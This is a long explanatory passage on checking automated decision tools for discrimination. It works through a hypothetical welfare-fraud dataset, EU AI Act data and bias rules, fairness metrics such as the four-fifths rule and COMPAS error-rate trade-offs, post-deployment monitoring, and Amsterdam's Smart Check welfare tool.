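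Checking one factor at a time can miss a combination that identifies a group. Suppose group B makes up half the claimants in the north and half in the south, and half the part-time workers and half the full-time workers. Neither region nor work pattern alone can predict group membership. But if group B's members all work part-time in the north and full-time in the south, while everyone else does the reverse, the two columns together identify them exactly. A more thorough reviewer trains a second model to predict group membership from all the columns at once. If that model does clearly better than guessing, the columns contain information about group membership.

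Once reviewers find a proxy, they still have to decide what to do with it. Irregular earnings, for example, may correlate with both ethnicity and real mistakes in claims. Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group is indirect discrimination, but *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that an organisation can justify the practice if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means. A correlation only shows where the agency needs that justification.

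### What is missing

In the example, investigators never checked 7,500 of the 10,000 claims. If the agency's database records every claim without proven fraud as "no fraud", those 7,500 claims, 375 of which are fraudulent, look the same as the claims investigators checked and cleared. Reviewers should separate the unchecked claims from the cleared ones before anyone trains a model.

Gaps in other columns can also cause harm. People with several employers may have more blanks in their earnings history. If a developer fills those blanks with the average, these claimants' incomes will seem steadier than they are. When a new claim shows their real earnings, the change may look suspicious.

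### Correcting the data

One common correction is to reweight the records, so that some count for more than others in training. In the version that the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, each record gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of all records that would have this group and this label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually does. The file has 125 recorded frauds among 10,000 claims, so P(fraud) is 0.0125, and each group has a probability of 0.5. The recorded frauds therefore get these weights:

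- Group A: 0.5 × 0.0125 / 0.01 = 0.625
- Group B: 0.5 × 0.0125 / 0.0025 = 2.5

Group A's 100 cases now count as 62.5, and so do group B's 25. The "no fraud" records get weights of 1.008 in group A and 0.992 in group B, which keeps each group's total at 5,000. Both groups end up with a fraud rate of 1.25%.

That is still a quarter of the true rate, because reweighting changes how much each of the 125 recorded cases counts but cannot add the 375 that investigators missed. This may not matter much for a tool that only ranks claims, but if a tool reported the probability of fraud, its figures would be far too low. Reweighting also makes the model depend heavily on a few records. Each group B case counts four times as much as a group A case, so an error in one has a larger effect. If investigators got three of the 25 group B cases wrong, 12% of the model's examples of fraud in that group would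 be false.

### Two histories behind one file

A second hypothetical agency checks 40% of each group, or 2,000 claims per group. In group A, 5% of people commit fraud, compared with 1.25% in group B, so investigators find 100 frauds in A and 25 in B.

The resulting file is identical to the first agency's, and because the formula uses only the counts, it gives the same weights. Those weights correct a distortion at the first agency but create one at the second, where one group commits fraud four times as often as the other. The second agency's model learns that the rates are equal, and as a result more honest people in group B will face an investigation. Reweighting to equal rates is right only if the true rates are equal, and nobody can tell from this file whether they are.

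Reviewers could settle this with a log of which claims the investigators checked. They could drop the unchecked claims and weight each checked one by the inverse of its chance of being checked. At the first agency, a group A claim would count 2.5 times (1/0.4) and a group B claim ten times (1/0.1), which gives 250 frauds in each group. At the second, every claim would count 2.5 times, which gives 250 frauds in group A and 62.5 in group B. Both results are correct but uncertain, particularly for group B at the first agency, where 25 frauds in 500 checks means a rate of 5%, give or take about two percentage points.

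This works because both agencies checked claims at random. Real investigators mostly follow tip-offs and hunches, so the fraud rate among the claims they check is weak evidence about the rest. An agency could spend a small part of its budget on random checks. Without them, giving groups equal weights is a policy decision to treat them equally when there is no better evidence. That can be a good decision, but the agency should present it as a policy decision and not as a repair of the data.

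### From skewed records to skewed results

Suppose the first agency trains a model on the uncorrected file, postcode separates the two groups perfectly, and nothing else in the file helps to predict fraud. The model will rank every claimant in group A above every claimant in group B. If investigators take the top 1,000, all of them will come from group A, and about 950 will be honest. If instead no column correlates with group membership, the list will have about 500 people from each group. A fourfold gap in the records can therefore lead to an even split or a list drawn entirely from group A, depending on the other columns.

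Research offers little help in predicting how large the gap in the results will be. Meding found in 2025 that methods for detecting and reducing bias in input data had received relatively little study, because most work on algorithmic fairness had focused on outputs. He also doubts that anyone can reliably predict the individual outputs of larger models. In an experiment on language models, Ryan Steed and colleagues (2022) also found that reducing stereotypes in a general model before adapting it to a particular task did little to reduce discrimination in that task. Biases in the smaller dataset used for the adaptation explained more of the discrimination, which is a reason to start a review with the data closest to the final use.

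### Writing it down

The last step is to document the data for people who did not collect it. The best-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues set out in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). It lists questions about why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses it suits and who maintains it.

The most valuable entry in a datasheet for the benefits files might be one sentence warning that "no fraud" includes 7,500 claims that nobody checked. A developer who reads it will handle the labels differently. But the data's owner fills in the datasheet, so the answers can be as uninformative as the pasted ones in the Canadian assessment. An owner who has lost the log of checks can only report that it is missing.

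### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that learn from data to do much of this review. The article covers the data used to train, tune and test a system. Providers must have suitable practices for handling the data's origin and original purpose, its labelling and cleaning, and any gaps. They must also state what they assume the data measures. An honest statement from the developers of the US health software would have said that they assumed medical spending measures medical need. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. For high-risk systems that do not learn from data, the rules apply only to the test data.

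Point (f) of the second paragraph requires providers to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Point (g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find.

Meding mainly criticises these provisions for covering a system's inputs but mostly leaving out its outputs. The Act has a rule on biased outputs, but it concerns systems that keep learning after launch, whose outputs can become their next inputs. The Act also never defines "bias". Providers have to judge in advance which biases are likely to lead to discrimination, although that depends on choices they may not have made yet, as the list of 1,000 claimants shows.

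The criticism of Article 10 is fair, but other parts of the Act fill some of the gap. Providers must assess risks to fundamental rights, and their technical documentation must include measures of potentially discriminatory impacts. Meding acknowledges both requirements and adds that ordinary discrimination law still applies to the results.

Another weakness is that the provider reviews the data, but the deployer uses the system. Van Bekkum describes a Greek firm that rents recruitment software to a Dutch employer. The firm must examine its data for bias, but it may know little about who applies for jobs in the Netherlands, and Article 10 doesn't explicitly require the employer to help.

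None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Looking for ethnic bias without knowing anyone's ethnicity

To compare groups, reviewers have to know who belongs to which. EU directives forbid discrimination on six grounds: age, sex, disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Reviewers can test for age and sex discrimination with ordinary personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation treats data about the other four grounds as special category data, which organisations may process only in listed cases. Van Bekkum argues that the regulation had in many situations effectively banned the test that would reveal discrimination on those four grounds.

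Organisations can ask people for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and someone who depends on an agency for rent money cannot easily refuse. If many people do refuse, those who consent may not represent the whole group. Public statistics are a weak substitute. Figures on ethnicity by postcode describe everyone in an area, while the student-grant body needs to know about students who receive grants.

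Ethnicity is hard to record even with permission. The EU's Court of Justice has held that no single criterion determines a person's ethnic origin. The meaning of ethnic categories also varies between countries. Researchers disagree over whether people should identify their own ethnicity or the organisation should apply fixed criteria, and that choice may make a measured gap between groups larger or smaller.

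### Article 4a

The original AI Act contained an exception in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union replaced it with a new Article 4a. A provider may use the exception only as far as it is "strictly necessary", and only if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
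2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. The provider controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
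6. Its records explain why it strictly needed this data and why other data could not achieve the same purpose.

Van Bekkum, writing about the same requirement in the old exception, takes the meaning of "strictly necessary" from the Court of Justice's rulings on data protection. The provider has to define its purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works, which often means using a sample. Reviewers need about 860 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the benefits files (2% against 0.5%) at the usual 5% significance level. The agency could therefore check for the gap using the ethnicity of roughly 1,700 claimants, and would struggle to justify collecting it for all 10,000.

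Some of the conditions are awkward in practice. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones, so making it requires a sample of real sensitive data. A provider may therefore have to use the exception to produce the data that would make the exception unnecessary. The duty to delete protects people against leaks, but a provider who wants to repeat the test a year later may have to collect the data again. The fourth condition does not make clear whether an outside auditor counts as another party.

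### Who else may look

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions and strict test apply. The purpose must be to deal with biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The European Union's reason for the new paragraph is that bias doesn't come only from the providers of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum describes one such case, the dating app Breeze. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Breeze could and should change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk, so the old exception did not give the company access to the ethnicity data it needed. The new paragraph can give it that access. It also answers part of van Bekkum's complaint about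 the Greek firm and the Dutch employer, because the employer may now run its own test on its applicants.

A deployer that suspects bias may collect the data needed to check for it, but the provision in Article 4a that allows this "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. An organisation that doesn't check can truthfully report that it knows of no gap, and so avoids having to explain one. Discrimination law still applies to it, but victims will find it harder to prove their case than against an organisation that checked. Article 4a doesn't change the duty that Article 10 will place on providers of high-risk systems to examine their data.

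Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, well before the duties in Article 10 start. The early date is meant to let providers prepare.

### The data protection authorities' concerns

The European Commission proposed the wider exception in November 2025, with a looser test. Providers of high-risk systems could process the data where "necessary", and everyone else where "necessary and proportionate". Two bodies had to give an opinion: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

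*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension in principle. It accepted that sensitive data creates risks for the people it describes, but also that undetected bias can harm many more people once a system is in use. It conceded that no list of high-risk systems can be complete.

They worried that a general permission to collect data on ethnicity or health "for bias testing" could be abused as a pretext for holding it. They therefore wanted lawmakers to restore the strict necessity requirement for everyone, and to limit the exception for lower-risk systems to cases where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also asked for examples of such systems and a clear statement of whether "may" meant a permission or a duty.

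Lawmakers accepted most of this. The law firm Cooley notes that they reinstated the strict necessity test for both high-risk and other systems. The preamble now gives permit-scoring tools as an example, and the last sentence of the second paragraph clarifies that "may" grants permission. However, the final text has no separate threshold for serious harm. Any bias likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination is enough, and a company could argue that this covers nearly every system that sorts people. The main protection against abuse is therefore the strict necessity test, which data protection authorities will have to enforce case by case.

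### The unfinished standards

Article 10 does not specify how representative the data must be or which biases a provider should look for. European technical standards are supposed to supply this detail. A joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the organisations responsible for these standards, is drafting one on bias and another on dataset quality.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for the bias standard from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft, prEN 18283, dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the design of the algorithm, so it covers more than the datasets in Article 10. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". That wording is a little worrying because the health software was biased even though it met its specification, which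 was to predict costs. The draft's reference to the AI Act should stop a provider from using its specification to exclude a bias, but much will depend on how the final text connects the specification to the Act.

The standard on datasets, prEN 18284, will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to DIN. The working group had a draft by June 2025, with sections on dataset governance and deliberately corrupted data. Neither standard appears among the main published ones in a 2026 overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. By contrast, Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted their quality management standard, which covers a provider's internal procedures, on 12 July 2026.

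CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision to speed up the committee's work by letting delayed drafts skip the final formal vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version. Critics cited by CMS object that the shorter procedure and a smaller circle of drafters weaken consensus. The objection is especially strong for bias, because the standard could be published before anyone addresses a comment that it defines bias too narrowly.

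After a standard is published, the European Commission must check it against the Act and have a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the part of the law it covers only after these steps.

In 2025 the committee decided not to standardise the exception for sensitive data. Davenport, the working group's convenor, explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the exception was a permission and not a requirement, that there was little earlier work to build on, and that the members did not know how to turn a phrase like "strictly necessary" into a technical rule. A provider that wants to test for ethnic bias today has legal permission to do so, but no standard for how much data it may collect.

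## What does testing a system show that a data review cannot?

Reviewers who had only the benefits agency's files could not predict whether a fourfold gap in the records would lead to an evenly split list of suspects or a list drawn from one group. Testers can find out by running the tool and counting the people it flags from each group. They can also find faults unrelated to the training data. In *An external stability audit framework* (2022), Alene Rhea and colleagues tested two commercial products that infer job applicants' personalities. One of them often scored the same résumé differently when it was submitted as a PDF than as plain text.

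### Building a test

Suppose an employer is considering a tool that reads job applications and selects people for interview. The test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that, for warehouse supervisor jobs, the tool finds at least as many qualified applicants as the employer's recruiters do, and misses no larger a share of qualified women than of qualified men. "The tool is fair and accurate" is too vague to test.

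The sample should resemble the people who will apply and exclude any applications used to train the tool. Testers also need to know who in the sample is qualified. Past hiring decisions are as unreliable a guide to this as the agency's past investigations are to fraud. A better method is for experienced assessors to interview everyone in the sample without seeing the tool's choices, but that is expensive, so many testers settle for the past decisions.

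Overall accuracy is usually a poor measure. If 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent, a program that never flags a claim is right 95% of the time. Testers therefore count false positives (honest claims flagged) and false negatives (fraudulent claims missed) separately.

Before it sees any results, the employer should set the threshold for rejecting the tool. Otherwise the managers who want the tool are likely to decide that whatever it scored is good enough.

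The test should also compare the tool with current practice by having the recruiters sort the same applications. Suppose the tool misses 40% of qualified men and 55% of qualified women. If the recruiters miss 50% and 65%, the tool is better for both groups, even though the gap between them is still 15 percentage points. If the recruiters miss 30% of each group, the employer should keep using them instead of the tool.

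The test report should give the tool's version and settings, the source of the sample, the people the testers left out and the uncertainty in each figure. It should also list every measure the testers calculated, because publishing only the most flattering of a dozen can mislead readers even if the published figure is accurate.

### Counting the mistakes

Most tests of group fairness use some of these four measures:

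- Selection rate = people selected / all applicants in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group
- False positive rate = unqualified people selected / all unqualified people in the group
- False negative rate = qualified people rejected / all qualified people in the group

Here is what the hiring tool does with 1,000 men and 800 women:

| | Men | Women |
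|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Selected | 300 | 192 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 24% |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 320 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 144 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 55% |
| Unqualified applicants | 600 | 480 |
| Unqualified but selected | 60 | 48 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |

The tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.80 (24% divided by 30%). The same share of men and women is qualified (40%), and the tool wrongly selects the same share of unqualified people in each group. The selection rates differ because it rejects 55% of qualified women but only 40% of qualified men. If it rejected qualified women at the men's rate, 48 more of them would get an interview.

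The impact ratio doesn't show this, because it doesn't account for who is qualified. The employer could raise the ratio to 1.0 by interviewing 48 more unqualified women, without helping any of the 176 qualified women the tool rejected.

### The four-fifths rule

US employers have long compared impact ratios with a benchmark of 0.80, which comes from guidelines on hiring procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate disadvantage for a group. They generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. The hiring tool meets the rule because its ratio, exactly 0.80, is not below four-fifths.

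This doesn't rule out adverse impact. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. If the tool really selected men and women at the same rate, a gap of six percentage points would appear by chance less than once in 200 tests of this size, so an agency could reasonably investigate.

A ratio below 0.80 does not prove unlawful discrimination. An employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it measures something the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, treats whether a screening device does this as the main question about it. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, report that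 as chair she called the four-fifths rule "a check" at the start of an investigation and was worried that employers and vendors treated a ratio of 0.80 as sufficient.

The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. NT Lakis, a law firm, notes that the federal personnel office removed references to them from its own rules, effective 31 July. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, and National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027.

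The DOJ opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). But it makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintended bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that stops testing could still lose a lawsuit, and would have less warning.

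### Small samples

Now suppose only 20 women apply, and the men's selection rate is still 30%. If the tool selects five women, their rate is 25%, the impact ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes. If it selects one fewer, their rate is 20%, the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails.

Chance alone will often decide a test like this. A tool that gives women the same 30% chance as men will select four or fewer out of 20 women, and so fail, about 24% of the time. A tool that gives women only a 20% chance will select five or more, and so pass, about 37% of the time. With 800 women, the first tool would fail only about once in 10,000 tests.

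Testers should publish a range with the ratio. Five selections out of 20 are compatible with a true selection rate from about 11% to 47%, a range too wide to be of much use to the employer. Error rates are even less certain because they use only part of the sample. If 40% of the 20 women are qualified, the false negative rate is based on eight people, and each person's result changes it by 12.5 percentage points.

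When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations let agencies consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. An employer can pool several years of applications, as long as neither the tool nor the job has changed much.

Small groups also tempt testers to check only broad categories, which can hide serious unfairness. Suppose a tool selects 40% of Black men and white women but 20% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women both have a selection rate of 30%, as do Black and white applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0. Yet Black women are half as likely to be selected as Black men. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering". Testers can find it by checking combinations of traits, although each combination has fewer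 people in it.

### When the true rates differ

In the hiring example, 40% of men and 40% of women were qualified. When the shares differ between groups, some measures of fairness conflict, and no tool can satisfy all of them unless it makes no mistakes.

The best-known dispute over this was about COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica reported on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied, also accurately, that in the same data Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a given score meant about the same thing for both groups.

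Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this could happen in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She showed that four quantities are tied together in any group:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group that really has the trait the tool is looking for, and precision is the share of selected people who have it. If two groups have different values of p, an imperfect tool with the same precision and the same false negative rate in both must have different false positive rates. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded new offence. (Those records depend partly on whom the police arrest, so the true rates may differ less.)

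Suppose a hospital uses the hiring tool to choose nurses. 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 500 of the women and 200 of the men are qualified. The developer ensures that the tool finds 60% of the qualified people in each group, and that 75% of the people it selects in each group are qualified. The tool then selects 400 women, including 100 who are unqualified, and 160 men, including 40 who are unqualified. The false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified applicants the tool selects, is 20% for women (100 out of 500) and 5% for men (40 out of 800).

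The developer could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 20%. The tool would then select 160 unqualified men along with the 120 qualified ones, and only 43% of the men it selected would be qualified. A manager who knew this would have good reason to trust the tool less when the applicant was a man.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, using calibration, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified. It is equally well calibrated for two groups if this holds in each group.

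The core of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of the qualified people in a group and x the average score of the unqualified people. If the score is calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal p, the share who are qualified:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives:

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

Equal treatment in this version means x and y are the same in both groups, so the left side is also the same. But the right side is 1 for the women in the nursing example and 0.25 for the men. Both equations can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score is never wrong.

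Developers can partly get around this. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that a calibrated score can sometimes equalise one of the two error rates. Developers do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people in the better-served group with that group's average, which discards correct information about those people. Developers can also set a different passing score for each group, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to do this by race or sex in employment tests.

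These results do not justify the gap in the original hiring tool, because equal shares of men and women were qualified. The developer should find out why the tool misses so many qualified women.

### Choosing a measure

When the measures conflict, choosing which mistakes matter most is a policy decision. Statisticians can calculate the consequences of each option, but they have no special authority to decide who should bear them.

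For the hiring tool, a false negative denies a qualified person a chance at a job, while a false positive means the employer spends an hour interviewing an unqualified one, so an employer could reasonably prioritize equal false negative rates. With the benefits tool, a false positive puts an honest claimant under investigation, so the agency has more reason to compare false positive rates, especially if a high rank stops payments immediately.

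Selection rates can also be the right measure when the records of who was qualified can't be trusted. Error rates calculated from those records will repeat their bias, and comparing selection rates avoids relying on them. But in the nursing example, even a tool that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.40. New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for some hiring tools but does not set a passing mark.

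Buyers should not leave the choice of fairness measure to the seller, who knows which one makes the product look best. Kaye and Dixon describe Chile's standard terms for government purchases of AI, which make the public body responsible for choosing suitable measures, though it is supposed to work with the seller on them.

### Unsuitable measures in official toolkits

Many organisations take their measures from a government guide or a free software package. For the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon examined 18 AI governance tools, mostly from governments and international bodies. They found that seven, or 39%, mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised.

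Programmers have turned the four-fifths rule into code and applied it outside US hiring. SHAP and LIME are ways of explaining a model's output. SHAP estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction, while LIME uses a simpler model to approximate the original model's behavior near one case. Both can mislead people who use them to explain how a complex model works as a whole.

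The 39% figure covers seven official tools listed for either fairness software or explanation methods, so it is not the share that recommend a bad fairness test. Four of the seven, or 22% of the sample, involved fairness software: two toolkits from Singapore, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, and a catalogue from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The other three, from Chile, India and the Inter-American Development Bank, were on the list only because of explanation methods.

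The finding also covers passing mentions. The US guide named AI Fairness 360, an IBM software package, as an example of guidance that agencies might consider. The package contains more than 70 fairness measures and 10 methods for reducing bias, according to the OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360*. Kaye and Dixon object to one of those methods, whose documentation cites research based on the 80% benchmark. An agency could use the package without ever running that method.

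The survey is good evidence that the rule has spread beyond its original setting, but it does not show how many agencies reached a wrong conclusion because of it. The spread is still a problem because a programmer in Singapore who sees "disparate impact: pass" may not know that the threshold comes from US employment guidelines, or that those guidelines contain exceptions for small samples and significant differences. The code will remain in use even if the EEOC withdraws the rule.

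The OECD accepted the criticism but did not remove the methods. Karine Perset, who leads its AI governance work, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool, and that it was adding a way for people to report problems (*Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*). Its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* still listed SHAP and LIME in November 2025, with a disclaimer that the OECD had not vetted or endorsed the entries. In December 2025 the OECD still listed Aequitas, another fairness package that Kaye and Dixon had criticised.

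A disclaimer protects the publisher more than the user. Users would benefit more from a short warning next to each method that gives the setting the method was designed for and the smallest sample it works with.

### Why a good test result may not last

A test shows how one version of a tool behaves on one sample, under the conditions the testers set up. Any of these can change after launch.

A change in the applicant pool can make a tool's selections worse even if the tool stays the same. The hiring tool selects 60% of qualified men and 10% of unqualified men. When 40% of male applicants are qualified, 80% of the men it selects are qualified. Suppose the employer then advertises more widely, and the qualified share falls to 10%. Of every 1,000 male applicants, the tool now selects 60 qualified and 90 unqualified men, so only 40% of the men it selects are qualified. Its error rates have not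 changed, but managers will find it much worse.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues, reports a test of a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital system. The warning system ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% its developer had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

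Testing a system where it will be used can also show how working conditions affect it. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues studied a Google system that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage. In Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had to take them in badly lit rooms. A test on clear images would have missed this problem.

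A software update can make a test result obsolete. The new version may be more accurate on average but less accurate for one group, or it may give everyone slightly higher scores, so that the old passing score selects far more people. The deployer may not know that the provider has changed the model, particularly if the tool runs on the provider's servers. Contracts should require providers to give notice of each new version and allow time to repeat the test before that version goes live.

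Testing can also show whether the people who use a system's output catch its errors. Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers tend to agree with the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

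But staff don't always follow the output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, which had shown some wrong scores because of a technical fault. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, apparently because they had other information about the family. The two studies' results may differ because the radiologists had little to go on besides the scan.

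Staff can also follow a tool selectively. If recruiters accept the hiring tool's rejections of women but reconsider the men it rejects, the final decisions will be more unequal than the tool's. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, therefore distinguishes between fairness according to a chosen measure and fair use by staff who have learned the system's strengths and limits. Testing the software alone covers only fairness according to the chosen measure.

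### Field trials and monitoring

An organisation can begin by running the tool on live applications without showing anyone the results. This reveals unreadable files, missing data and unexpected applicants before they affect a decision. It can't reveal how staff will respond to the output, because they haven't seen it.

A field trial measures the combined work of staff and software. In the strongest design, the organisation assigns cases at random to the new process or the old one and compares the outcomes. Kristina Lång and colleagues did this in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women. In the old process, two radiologists read every scan. In the new one, software sorted the scans by risk, and most went to a single radiologist, who also saw the software's marks. Results published in 2023 showed that the new process found 244 cancers, compared with 203 for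 the old one, and required 44% fewer readings.

A trial like this answers the question that matters to patients, but it takes years and many participants. An employer could run a smaller one by assigning vacancies at random to the tool or to recruiters. But the employer would have to wait to see how the new employees performed, and the provider may have released another version by then.

The effects measured in a test can also fade. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied a Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Judges changed their decisions at first but then drifted back towards their old habits. An evaluation that ended after the first few months would have overstated the effect.

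After launch, the organisation should record the tool's version, the share of each group it selects, and each case where staff overrule it. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate. The organisation should also decide in advance who can suspend the tool and what result would require them to do so.

Error rates are harder to monitor, because the employer learns how well the people it hired perform but not how the people it rejected would have done. The first stage could keep rejecting qualified women, and the performance records would not show it. To detect this, the employer has to interview a large random sample of rejected applicants. If it interviewed only 100 rejected men and 100 rejected women from the earlier example, it would expect to find about 23 qualified men and 29 qualified women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

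Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If 20 women apply each month and the employer uses the four-fifths rule every time, a tool that treats men and women equally has a 24% chance of failing in any month and a 96% chance of failing at least once in a year. Managers who see repeated false alarms will learn to ignore them. Pooling the year's results for all 240 women cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 2%, but a real problem could continue for months before anyone notices. A sensible compromise is to check the figures monthly, investigate large changes at once, and base formal decisions on pooled results.

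## What happened when governments checked their welfare fraud systems?

Amsterdam built a tool much like the one in the benefits example, then scrapped it after putting it through almost every check described so far, including a pilot on real applicants. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found large differences between groups in its fraud model, but kept using the model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

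In 2019 it became public that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. The accusations pushed families into debt, and the government resigned over them in 2021. Public bodies responded to this and similar cases by writing rules for themselves. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Dutch human rights institute, lists a guide to "non-discrimination by design" that the interior ministry commissioned in 2021, a 2022 fairness handbook from Amsterdam, and a 2024 national collection of such guidance.

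### What Amsterdam wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payment. A city policy adviser told reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

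The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection. According to the Pulitzer Center article, one internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. One employee there checked whether an application needed investigating and another investigated it, according to *Researchworthiness*,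 the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register. A third employee, from the income department, made the final decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with these records. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label depended on each employee's interpretation.

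### The clients' council

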